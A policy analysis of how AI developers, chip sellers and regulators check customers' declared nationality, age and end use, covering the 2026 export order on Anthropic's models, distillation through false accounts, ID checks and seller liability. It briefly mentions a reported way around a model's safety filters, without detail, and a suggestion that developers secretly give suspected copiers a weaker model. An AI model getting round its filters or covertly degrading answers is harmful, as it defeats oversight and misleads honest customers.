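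The record so far is fairly encouraging. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of model copying, involved a Fable or Mythos model. But the report covers only misuse that Anthropic found, and Fable was public for less than three months of that period.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company then switched off both models for everyone.

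Anthropic had no way of checking its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. American users were entitled to the models but couldn't prove it, so all of them were wrongly shut out, a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent. Identity checks like OpenAI's would have helped only some of them, since an ordinary US driving licence generally doesn't show citizenship. Business verification wouldn't show which employees of an American company are foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

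The government acted after a trusted partner reported a way around Fable's filters. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Even if the government was right about the danger, nationality was a crude way to limit it, because the order would have let an American criminal use Fable while barring a Canadian accountant.

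Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. The Commerce Department relied partly on a provision about diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the requirement to every foreign person. It also treated API access as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier advice on cloud software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

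On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In the same period, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the White House's request, but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set by law.

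Approved lists are practical because officials can review a few dozen organisations quickly and may hold intelligence about them that a developer lacks. But a company left off the list needs to know what it would have to prove to be added and where it can appeal. A developer and a Commerce Secretary negotiating exemptions under pressure are unlikely to settle those questions for companies outside the talks.

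### The removed control on model weights

Whoever obtains a copy of a model's weights can run the model without an account, and the developer can't withdraw the copy. In January 2025 BIS's AI Diffusion Rule created a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the weights. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the requirement stayed legally in effect even though BIS wasn't enforcing the rule, which left companies to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

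Morrison Foerster reports that the remote access rule removed the control on model weights and its classification number, ECCN 4E091, in November 2026. An American developer that wants to run a closed model in a Brazilian data centre therefore no longer faces a licence requirement written specifically for weights, though the chips may need a licence.

The removal changes little in the short term because BIS never enforced the control and developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. But it leaves US policy inconsistent, because in June the Commerce Department treated answering a foreigner's question through an API as an export, and in November it dropped its only standing control on weights, even though the loss of weights cannot be reversed. The department can still send a developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and a developer's data centre can still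 come under the remote access rule if the developer supplies models to restricted-country companies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that developers know in advance which models concern the government.

### False accounts and resold access

The best evidence on false declarations to AI developers comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil them without permission, often from countries where the developer doesn't offer its services.

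Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using false accounts to copy Claude's abilities, attributing more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September it published higher figures for Alibaba, according to a Reuters report in Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

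| Anthropic's account | Period | False accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Varies by company | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June: operators affiliated with Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| September: Alibaba | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added together, but their patterns of use were very different. The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy office worker might reach, so a limit on individual use would have caught very little. At the September peak, a little over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly one per account every 100 seconds, day and night.

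In the February cases, the Chinese developers could not buy from Anthropic directly, so much of the traffic came through commercial services that resell access to American models. One such network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. As with chip resellers, the supplier could see the account but not who was using it.

The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reached similar conclusions in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes their access to models through APIs, clouds and aggregators, some of which automatically obscure details about the user. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

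China has rejected the allegations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for export controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem. But it says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, and it describes specific evidence, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The case that large-scale copying took place is strong, but it is harder to judge whether Chinese developers depend on it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how widespread the practice is in China's AI sector.

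### Checks at sign-up and during use

After the February cases, Anthropic strengthened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the account types that false customers had exploited most often. These accounts probably attract false claims because they offer advantages over ordinary accounts, such as lower prices or wider permissions. Checking them more closely follows the same logic as the audits in Townsend's lending model.

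During use, a developer can compare what customers do with what they declared. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs the agencies recommend watching for, including use around the clock without idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. If a one-person subscription handles as much work as a whole company, its use does not match what the customer declared, whatever name is on it.

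Checks during use can also catch someone who has taken over a genuine account. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check at sign-up would not have prevented this, because the rightful owner could have passed it.

Behaviour is weaker evidence when the requests come from real people. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its answers. Such requests would be as varied as ordinary use because real users wrote them. Developers can also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as hard to stop. In that case the account holder's identity is real,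 and the declared status becomes false only when the records are sold.

Early detection matters because a developer can't take back answers it has already given. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so closing the accounts could still limit what MiniMax collected. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Answers from the newest model were evidently the most useful to MiniMax, so even a late cut-off had some value.

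Closing accounts achieves little if new ones are easy to open. Suppose a network runs 20,000 accounts, the developer closes each one after ten days on average, and the network replaces it a day later. The network keeps 91 per cent of its capacity and needs about 1,800 new accounts a day. If each account required a different person's physical ID, as OpenAI's identity verification does, the network would need about 1,800 new people a day. A sign-up check that seems weak alone can make later checks much more effective.

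A developer could require ID from every user, but many honest users would fail the check or refuse to take it. In an example with assumed rates, a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are false. Monitoring flags 90 per cent of the false accounts and 0.5 per cent of the genuine ones. An ID check stops half the false accounts it examines, and 5 per cent of genuine users fail or refuse it.

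| Approach | False accounts stopped | Genuine accounts shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Close every flagged account | 22,500 | About 50,000 |
| Ask only flagged accounts for ID | 11,250 | About 2,500 |
| Ask every account for ID | 12,500 | About 500,000 |

Asking only flagged accounts for ID stops nearly as many false accounts as asking everyone, and shuts out 200 times fewer genuine users. But false accounts can get answers from the model until monitoring flags them. A developer can reduce this problem by also asking for ID at sign-up for its most capable models or very high usage limits.

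The agencies also suggest that developers send suspected copiers to a less capable model without telling them, or vary the answers to make them less useful for training. Secrecy helps because a copier who knows the developer has found one account can switch to another. But in this example more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to genuine customers, who would pay for one model and receive another without knowing they had reason to complain. Secret changes are easier to defend after an investigation has confirmed the copying than when monitoring has only flagged an account.

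The agencies also recommend that model developers, clouds and aggregators compare the activity they see, because copiers spread their work across many providers to avoid detection. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Companies can share traffic patterns without exchanging customers' identity documents, which limits the harm if one of them makes a mistake.

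### Age as a declared status

Developers also need to know whether a user is a child. Unlike ownership, age is a fact that thousands of services need to know about the same person, so one check could serve them all. Lawmakers have placed the duty to check age at different points.

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has required services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks for users in the UK. Texas passed a law in 2025 that would require app stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked it that December, before it took effect, and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. As enacted in 2025, California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems, from 1 January 2027, to ask for the user's age at set-up and pass an age bracket, such as 13 to 15,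 to apps that request it.

A check at the device or app store involves few companies, and a chatbot that receives only an age bracket doesn't need to see an ID. But California's version relies on whoever sets up the device to tell the truth, and a family may share one tablet. A check by the chatbot service can test the person using it at that moment, although an adult can pass the check and then hand over the phone. It also requires people to prove their age to many companies, some of which they have little reason to trust. For a general chatbot, an age signal from the device combined with attention to what the user writes seems a reasonable default, with stronger proof of age for adult content.

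### Errors and privacy

Identity checks block some people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's staff can't override a verification result, and the company doesn't explain individual decisions. A user who fails keeps their existing access but can't use the products that require verification.

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum show how identity checks can go wrong. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese ID card in Chinese while the account name was in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked before the developer could try a passport. Another user, ryanlldridge, sent a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical ID and found that verification was no longer available to the organisation. Both users apparently had valid documents, and a second attempt or a human reviewer could have settled the matter in minutes. Such mistakes are also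 likely to affect people more if their names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Two complaints can't establish an error rate, and OpenAI publishes none on its verification page.

Collecting documents creates a further risk, because criminals and spies steal identity records. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In a separate case, criminals stole hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a technology company. A developer can limit the damage from a theft by keeping only the result of each check and deleting the document images, but it will have less evidence if it needs to investigate an account.

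Checks during use also reduce privacy. Anthropic required that Fable customers' data be retained for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy carried "real costs" with customers. A law firm or hospital may find this harder to accept than sending one employee's passport, because the stored conversations can contain information about its clients or patients, who never dealt with the developer.

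## Who is liable when a declared status is false

The party that lied about its status is often the hardest to punish. It may be a shell company with no assets, or it may be in a country whose government won't help American officials. Governments therefore hold other parties liable as well, usually the seller, and have to decide what those parties must have known or done to be liable.

### Four possible rules

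| Rule | When the seller is liable | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever the goods reach a barred buyer without a licence, regardless of fault | Any check that costs less than the penalties it avoids | Careful sellers pay too, and may refuse doubtful buyers |
| Knowledge | Only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the status was false | Following up warning signs | Sellers may gain by not asking |
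| Safe harbour | Only if it skipped a prescribed check | Doing the prescribed checks | No reason to do more, and liars can prepare for the list |
| Joint liability | When another party in the chain breaks the rules and doesn't pay | Choosing trading partners with care | A rich company pays for others' misconduct |

In the alleged diversion of 74 servers from Taiwan to China, the sellers' liability would depend on the rule chosen. They had a signed statement, documents about the end user and a site inspection, so a safe harbour based on those steps would have protected them. A strict rule would have made them liable anyway. Under a knowledge rule, their liability would depend partly on what their staff knew. US law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn while doing their jobs, and prosecutors allege that a Super Micro sales manager helped the buyers prepare their paperwork.

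A safe harbour works best when officials know better than sellers which checks are effective, and when they update the list of required checks as liars adapt. It also helps small sellers, which can't afford a lawyer's opinion on every order. Strict liability suits large companies better, because they can compare how different checks perform across thousands of sales.

### Which rules apply to exporters

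The EAR include both strict-liability and knowledge-based violations. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* begins its list of violations with a ban on any conduct contrary to the regulations, and this ban doesn't mention knowledge. Separate provisions cover causing or aiding a violation, and dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation.

| Conduct | Does liability require knowledge? |
|---|---|
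| Sending a controlled chip to a country that requires a licence, without one | No |
| Supplying a company on the Entity List without a licence | Disputable |
| Supplying a data centre that gives restricted-country companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP | Yes, but BIS presumes it if the data centre withholds information |
| Dealing in goods connected with a violation | Yes |

It is disputable whether a supplier must know that a customer is on the Entity List to be liable, because sources describe the rules differently. BIS's *General Prohibitions* forbids "knowingly" supplying barred end users, but Mondaq's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* describes the Entity List requirement as a strict-liability offence that a company can also commit knowingly. The Affiliates Rule would extend the problem to customers' owners. Mondaq (2026) warns that not knowing who owns a customer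 won't be a complete defence for an exporter, though it may reduce the penalty.

BIS penalises honest mistakes. One American exporter paid a $500,000 penalty for 74 shipments to a company on the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*. The listed company was a packaging firm that a customer had chosen, and a data-entry error kept it out of the exporter's screening system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Illegal Exports to Russia Hit with $3.3 Million Penalty* describes another company that knew its buyers were Russian but not that its goods had started to need a licence. It still received a $3.3 million penalty, part of it suspended.

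Selling through intermediaries doesn't remove liability either. In a case described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations*, a company sold through distributors to listed buyers in China. BIS alleged that the company knew where the goods were going but didn't know that it needed a licence. Knowledge under the EAR therefore means knowing the facts of a sale, and a seller that knows them can't defend itself by saying it misread the law.

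What a seller knew still matters a great deal to the penalty, because enforcement agencies treat knowledge as an aggravating factor even where the offence doesn't require it (Greenberg Traurig, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, 2025). Knowledge can also be easier to prove than a seller expects. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay $140 million to settle criminal and civil cases over exports to China. The BIS part of the settlement was based on what Cadence had "reason to know", including facts it was aware were highly probable, according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025).

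### What the penalties are

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). The dollar figure did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data they needed for the calculation, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). For wilful violations, a court can fine the offender up to $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years.

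BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting American goods or receiving them. For a server maker that depends on NVIDIA's chips, this could be worse than a fine. The government can also seize the goods, and BIS can bar accountants and freight forwarders from representing clients before it.

BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. A few large cases account for much of the increase. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* counts 53 completed administrative actions in the 2025 financial year, with civil penalties of $108 million. Cadence's penalty accounted for $95 million of that, so the other 52 averaged about $250,000. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, which carry no fine.

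In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay a $252 million penalty. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, called this the statutory maximum, which implies illegal sales of about $126 million. He told Congress that the financial penalties in the export control statute were still "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. In July, his superior Jeffrey Kessler said administrative penalties in 2026 had already doubled from the previous year (his testimony is in Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, 2026).

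Peters's argument is strong when the seller is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a seller makes a 10 per cent profit, or $50,000, on a $500,000 server. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, so a knowingly illegal sale is profitable on average if the chance of receiving that penalty is below 5 per cent. Prison and denial orders change this calculation, but prosecutors must prove wilfulness before anyone goes to prison.

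A maximum penalty tied to the price suits rented computing power poorly, because the rent is a poor guide to the harm. In the version of BIS's settlement guidance that CustomsMobile reproduces, the value of a transaction involving a lease is generally the value of the lease. If BIS applied this to rented compute, a one-week rental of 758 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour would be worth about $255,000, and the maximum for a single violation would be about $510,000. A tenant could complete a valuable training run in that week. BIS could, however, charge several violations or measure the provider's benefit in another way.

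A company that reports its own violation usually pays less. The report counts only if BIS receives it before the government has learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. Data centres that served Chinese tenants before November are therefore under pressure to report soon, because a supplier or a former employee may report first. BIS can refer a case to prosecutors even after a company discloses, and it treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Exyte, an engineering company that disclosed unlawful transfers inside China, paid $1.5 million when the maximum was $5.7 million. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) notes that BIS still charged Exyte with having "caused" the violations.

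### How liability moves down the chain

The buyer's promise not to re-export has legal force beyond the contract. The EAR prohibit false statements made in connection with an export, including statements that reach officials "indirectly through any other person". A buyer that lies on a seller's form can break US law without ever writing to BIS. The statement remains in effect after the sale. If a buyer truthfully declares in January that it will use the servers itself and decides in June to resell them, it must immediately notify BIS in writing. Few foreign buyers are likely to know this unless the seller's form tells them.

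Contracts can extend the same promise along the chain if each company requires its buyer to accept the restrictions, impose them on the next buyer and pay compensation for a breach. The European Union has made a version of this compulsory since March 2024. EU exporters of certain sensitive goods, including processors, must prohibit re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries, include adequate remedies for a breach, and inform the authorities if the buyer commits one.

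Even if a contract clause makes the buyer liable for a false status, the seller can normally sue only that buyer, not companies further down the chain. Suppose a server maker sells $10 million of servers to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to a shell company that sends them to China. The server maker can claim from the distributor, and the distributor from the reseller. If the distributor owes the full $10 million and the reseller has only $500,000, the distributor bears the other $9.5 million. The distributor therefore has a strong reason to check its resellers' finances and ask for insurance or a bank guarantee. It also has a reason to refuse the clause, so only suppliers with bargaining power can insist on one. NVIDIA has that power while demand for its chips exceeds supply.

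Regulation can apply to parties that never signed anything. The remote access rule's control on data centres applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, as Steptoe explains. After a change of use, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer can be required to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review.

That leaves some doubt about colocation, in which a data centre provides the building, power and cooling for a tenant's own servers. A tenant that starts selling computing power to a Chinese company has changed the servers' use, possibly without the landlord's knowledge. Greenberg Traurig warns that such landlords may once have assumed that export controls didn't concern them, and advises them to find out who owns the GPUs in their buildings, who has access to them and why. In Taiwan, the accused Chief Telecom manager compared his company's role to a landlord's.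 Under US rules, that comparison would help only if the company didn't know of a violation.

### General Prohibition 10

The broadest provision is General Prohibition 10. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport or service an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. No licence exception applies. Much as with stolen goods, a later holder that learns of the original violation can't simply continue using or dealing in the item.

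For example, suppose a university buys 20 second-hand servers from a dealer that obtained them through a false end-user statement. If the university doesn't know this and hasn't ignored any warning signs, it hasn't broken this prohibition. A year later, investigators tell it about the false statement. From then on, running, repairing or selling the servers is a violation unless BIS authorises it.

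BIS used the prohibition in May 2025 against Huawei's Ascend chips. It reasoned that Chinese companies had probably used American technology to design or make them, so a licence had probably been required. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that BIS presumes the chips are tainted for American and foreign users alike. This presumption is hard to overcome in practice. A data centre in Malaysia that ran Ascend chips would have to stop using them until its supplier showed that BIS had authorised them or the data centre obtained authorisation itself.

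Using a chip therefore became the offence, even though the user took no part in any export. This makes tainted chips less attractive to companies that do business with the United States, but it does little to deter a Chinese cloud company that has already lost access to American chips.

Banks have much more to lose than resellers, because a foreign bank that clears payments in dollars can't ignore an American penalty as easily. BIS warned financial institutions about General Prohibition 10 in October 2024, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). But a bank sees payments and invoices, which seldom show where the servers are. It's better placed to notice a property company paying for AI chips than a good forgery. A distributor that advances the money for an order, as Albatron did in Taiwan, is also a financier, though the prohibition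 would apply to it only if it knew of a violation.

### When a third party makes a good enforcer

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory in *Gatekeepers: The Anatomy of a Third-Party Enforcement Strategy* (1986). A gatekeeper is a private party that can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. Kraakman argued that making gatekeepers liable is justified when:

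- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it;
- gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it;
- they can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers can find in the market;
- the law can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

*Shell buyers* meet the opening condition almost perfectly, because they have nothing to lose. This is the main reason for making anyone else liable.

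*Resellers* profit from the sale, so they have little reason of their own to refuse it. They can easily detect many lies because they see the buyer's papers and bank account. But a refused buyer can try another reseller. If each reseller turns away a buyer with a false status 90 per cent of the time, a buyer that approaches ten has a 65 per cent chance of finding one that will sell. A dishonest reseller can charge extra to cooperate, and if it has few assets, liability deters it no more than it deters the shell. Reseller liability works better when a chip designer authorises only a few resellers and can drop them.

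*Data centres* know more about who is using the chips than anyone except the tenants, and most would lose heavily if they couldn't buy new ones. But those covered by the remote access rule are abroad, where an American fine may be hard to collect. BIS can instead threaten to cut off their future supply. Crowell & Moring notes that BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US interests even if the company has broken no US law. Like the withholding duty, this threat is weaker against an operator that doesn't need more American chips.

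A chip designer or large server maker is hard to bypass and can pay a penalty, but it knows little about a data centre's tenants. Under the remote access rule, it must withhold its goods until the data centre, which knows more about those tenants, answers. This arrangement doesn't depend on a foreign court, but it works only if the answer is true.

### What tax law does with missing or false status

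Tax authorities face a similar problem, because the tax a recipient owes on a payment can depend on a status the payer can't see. American companies that pay dividends or certain other income to foreigners generally have to withhold 30 per cent for US tax. The recipient can claim a lower rate under a treaty by giving the payer a signed form.

A payer that holds a valid form may rely on it unless it knows, or has reason to know, that the form is wrong. A payer without a form must follow presumptions about who the payee is, and often has to withhold tax. If it pays in full when it should have withheld, it is liable for the tax. The payee remains liable too, but the Internal Revenue Service collects the tax only once.

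This combines three of the rules. The payer is strictly liable until it has the form. The form then gives the payer a safe harbour, which ends when the payer has reason to doubt the form. The remote access rule has a similar structure but does not prescribe a form.

The tax system can apply a strict default because refunds correct its mistakes. Suppose an undocumented investor is due a dividend of $100,000 and would qualify for a 15 per cent treaty rate. The payer sends the investor $70,000 and the government $30,000, and the investor later claims back $15,000. Chip buyers have no equivalent of this refund or the one for diesel tax.

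Staged delivery offers some of the same protection. Super Micro's deliveries in Taiwan were of two, 64 and 64 servers. If an independent engineer had needed to find each delivery running at the declared site before the next one left, false buyers would have had to keep many of the servers in place to obtain the rest. The first check would have had little value because two servers would have been easy to keep there, but the later check on 64 servers would have been much harder to pass.

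Value added tax (VAT) offers a different design. Normally a seller charges VAT and passes it to the state, and a business buyer reclaims it. In missing-trader fraud, the seller keeps the tax and disappears, while the state still refunds the buyer. On chips worth €1 million at a 20 per cent rate, the state loses €200,000.

Under the reverse charge, the seller doesn't collect the tax. The buyer records the €200,000 as both owed and reclaimable, so the tax never passes through a company that might disappear with it. EU law has let member states apply this to mobile phones and integrated circuits, and the UK introduced it for phones and computer chips in 2007. But the state must then trust the buyer's declared status as a registered business. A false buyer can obtain goods without paying VAT, sell them to consumers and keep the tax.

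For AI chips, the nearest equivalent to the VAT reverse charge is rental, because a tenant that disappears can't take the chips with it. Both reduce what the other party can take, without making it more honest.

The UK has also used joint liability. Under section 77A of the Value Added Tax Act, a business that buys phones or computer equipment can be liable for VAT that someone else in the supply chain failed to pay, if it knew or had reasonable grounds to suspect that the VAT would go unpaid. The law presumes such grounds if the price was below the lowest that a buyer could reasonably expect on the open market. The buyer can rebut the presumption by showing that the low price was unrelated to unpaid VAT.

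A similar presumption could work for chips, with the price test reversed. A buyer that offers 30 per cent more than the going rate probably expects to resell the servers for even more. Officials could prove the price from an invoice more easily than they could prove what a salesman thought. But honest buyers also pay extra when chips are scarce, so officials would need to compare the offer with other prices from the same month.

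### When sellers refuse too many customers

Heavy liability can make refusing buyers cheaper than checking them. The server seller earns $50,000 on a sale. If strict liability brings a $1 million penalty for each buyer whose declared status is false, the seller breaks even when the chance of a false declaration is 5 per cent. The table applies this to the example of 1,000 buyers, 20 of whom declare a false status.

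| Group of buyers | Chance that a buyer is false | Expected penalty per server | Genuine buyers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, with no other information | 2% | $20,000 | 0 |
| Those in the five newly controlled countries | 7% | $70,000 | 186 |
| Those flagged by the early check | 17% | About $170,000 | 49 |

The seller would drop every buyer in the five countries, although 93 per cent of them are honest. If officials punished only one violation in ten, the expected penalties would fall to a tenth and the seller would serve everyone, including the buyers it had flagged. The same rule can therefore lead a seller to refuse too many buyers or check too little, depending on how often officials enforce it.

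A thorough check may give the seller a better option. If a reliable check costs $10,000, the seller can check a buyer in one of the five countries before shipping and still expect to earn about $36,500. If the check costs $50,000, a one-server order is no longer worth taking, but a ten-server order is. Strict liability therefore tends to exclude small buyers in suspect groups, because the cost of checking them takes up more of the profit on a small order.

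Banks have behaved in much this way under anti-money-laundering rules, closing accounts to avoid the risk of a whole category of customer, a practice known as de-risking. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the regulators and 75 per cent of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent accounts, which banks use to make payments abroad through one another. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that 80 per cent had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. It also estimated that 80 per cent had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted closer supervision.

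These surveys don't show how many of the closures were mistakes. Some customers had made suspicious transactions or hadn't answered the bank's questions, and the rules are meant to get such accounts closed. Liability may also not be the main cause. The US Treasury concluded in its 2023 strategy on de-risking that profitability was the primary factor, though compliance costs reduce profits. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, replied to criticism in 2014 that its standards call for judging customers case by case and don't require banks to drop whole categories. That is accurate, but a bank still has reason to drop whole categories if it expects a fine for wrongly accepting a customer and no penalty for refusing customers unnecessarily.

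Chip sellers may be moving towards the same position. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) observes that penalties are rising while government training for exporters has slowed. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. A seller that can't find out which checks are enough can safely do only two things: apply for a licence or decline the order. Large cloud companies can wait for a licence, but a start-up in Kuala Lumpur that wants four servers may find that nobody will apply for one.

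Some differences from banking also make mass refusal less likely. A single server earns a seller far more than most bank accounts earn a bank, so a thorough check is easier to justify. American companies want to win customers in Southeast Asia before Chinese suppliers do. The risk of over-refusal is therefore probably greatest for small orders and at small cloud providers, whose checks cost about as much per tenant as a large provider's but protect much less revenue.
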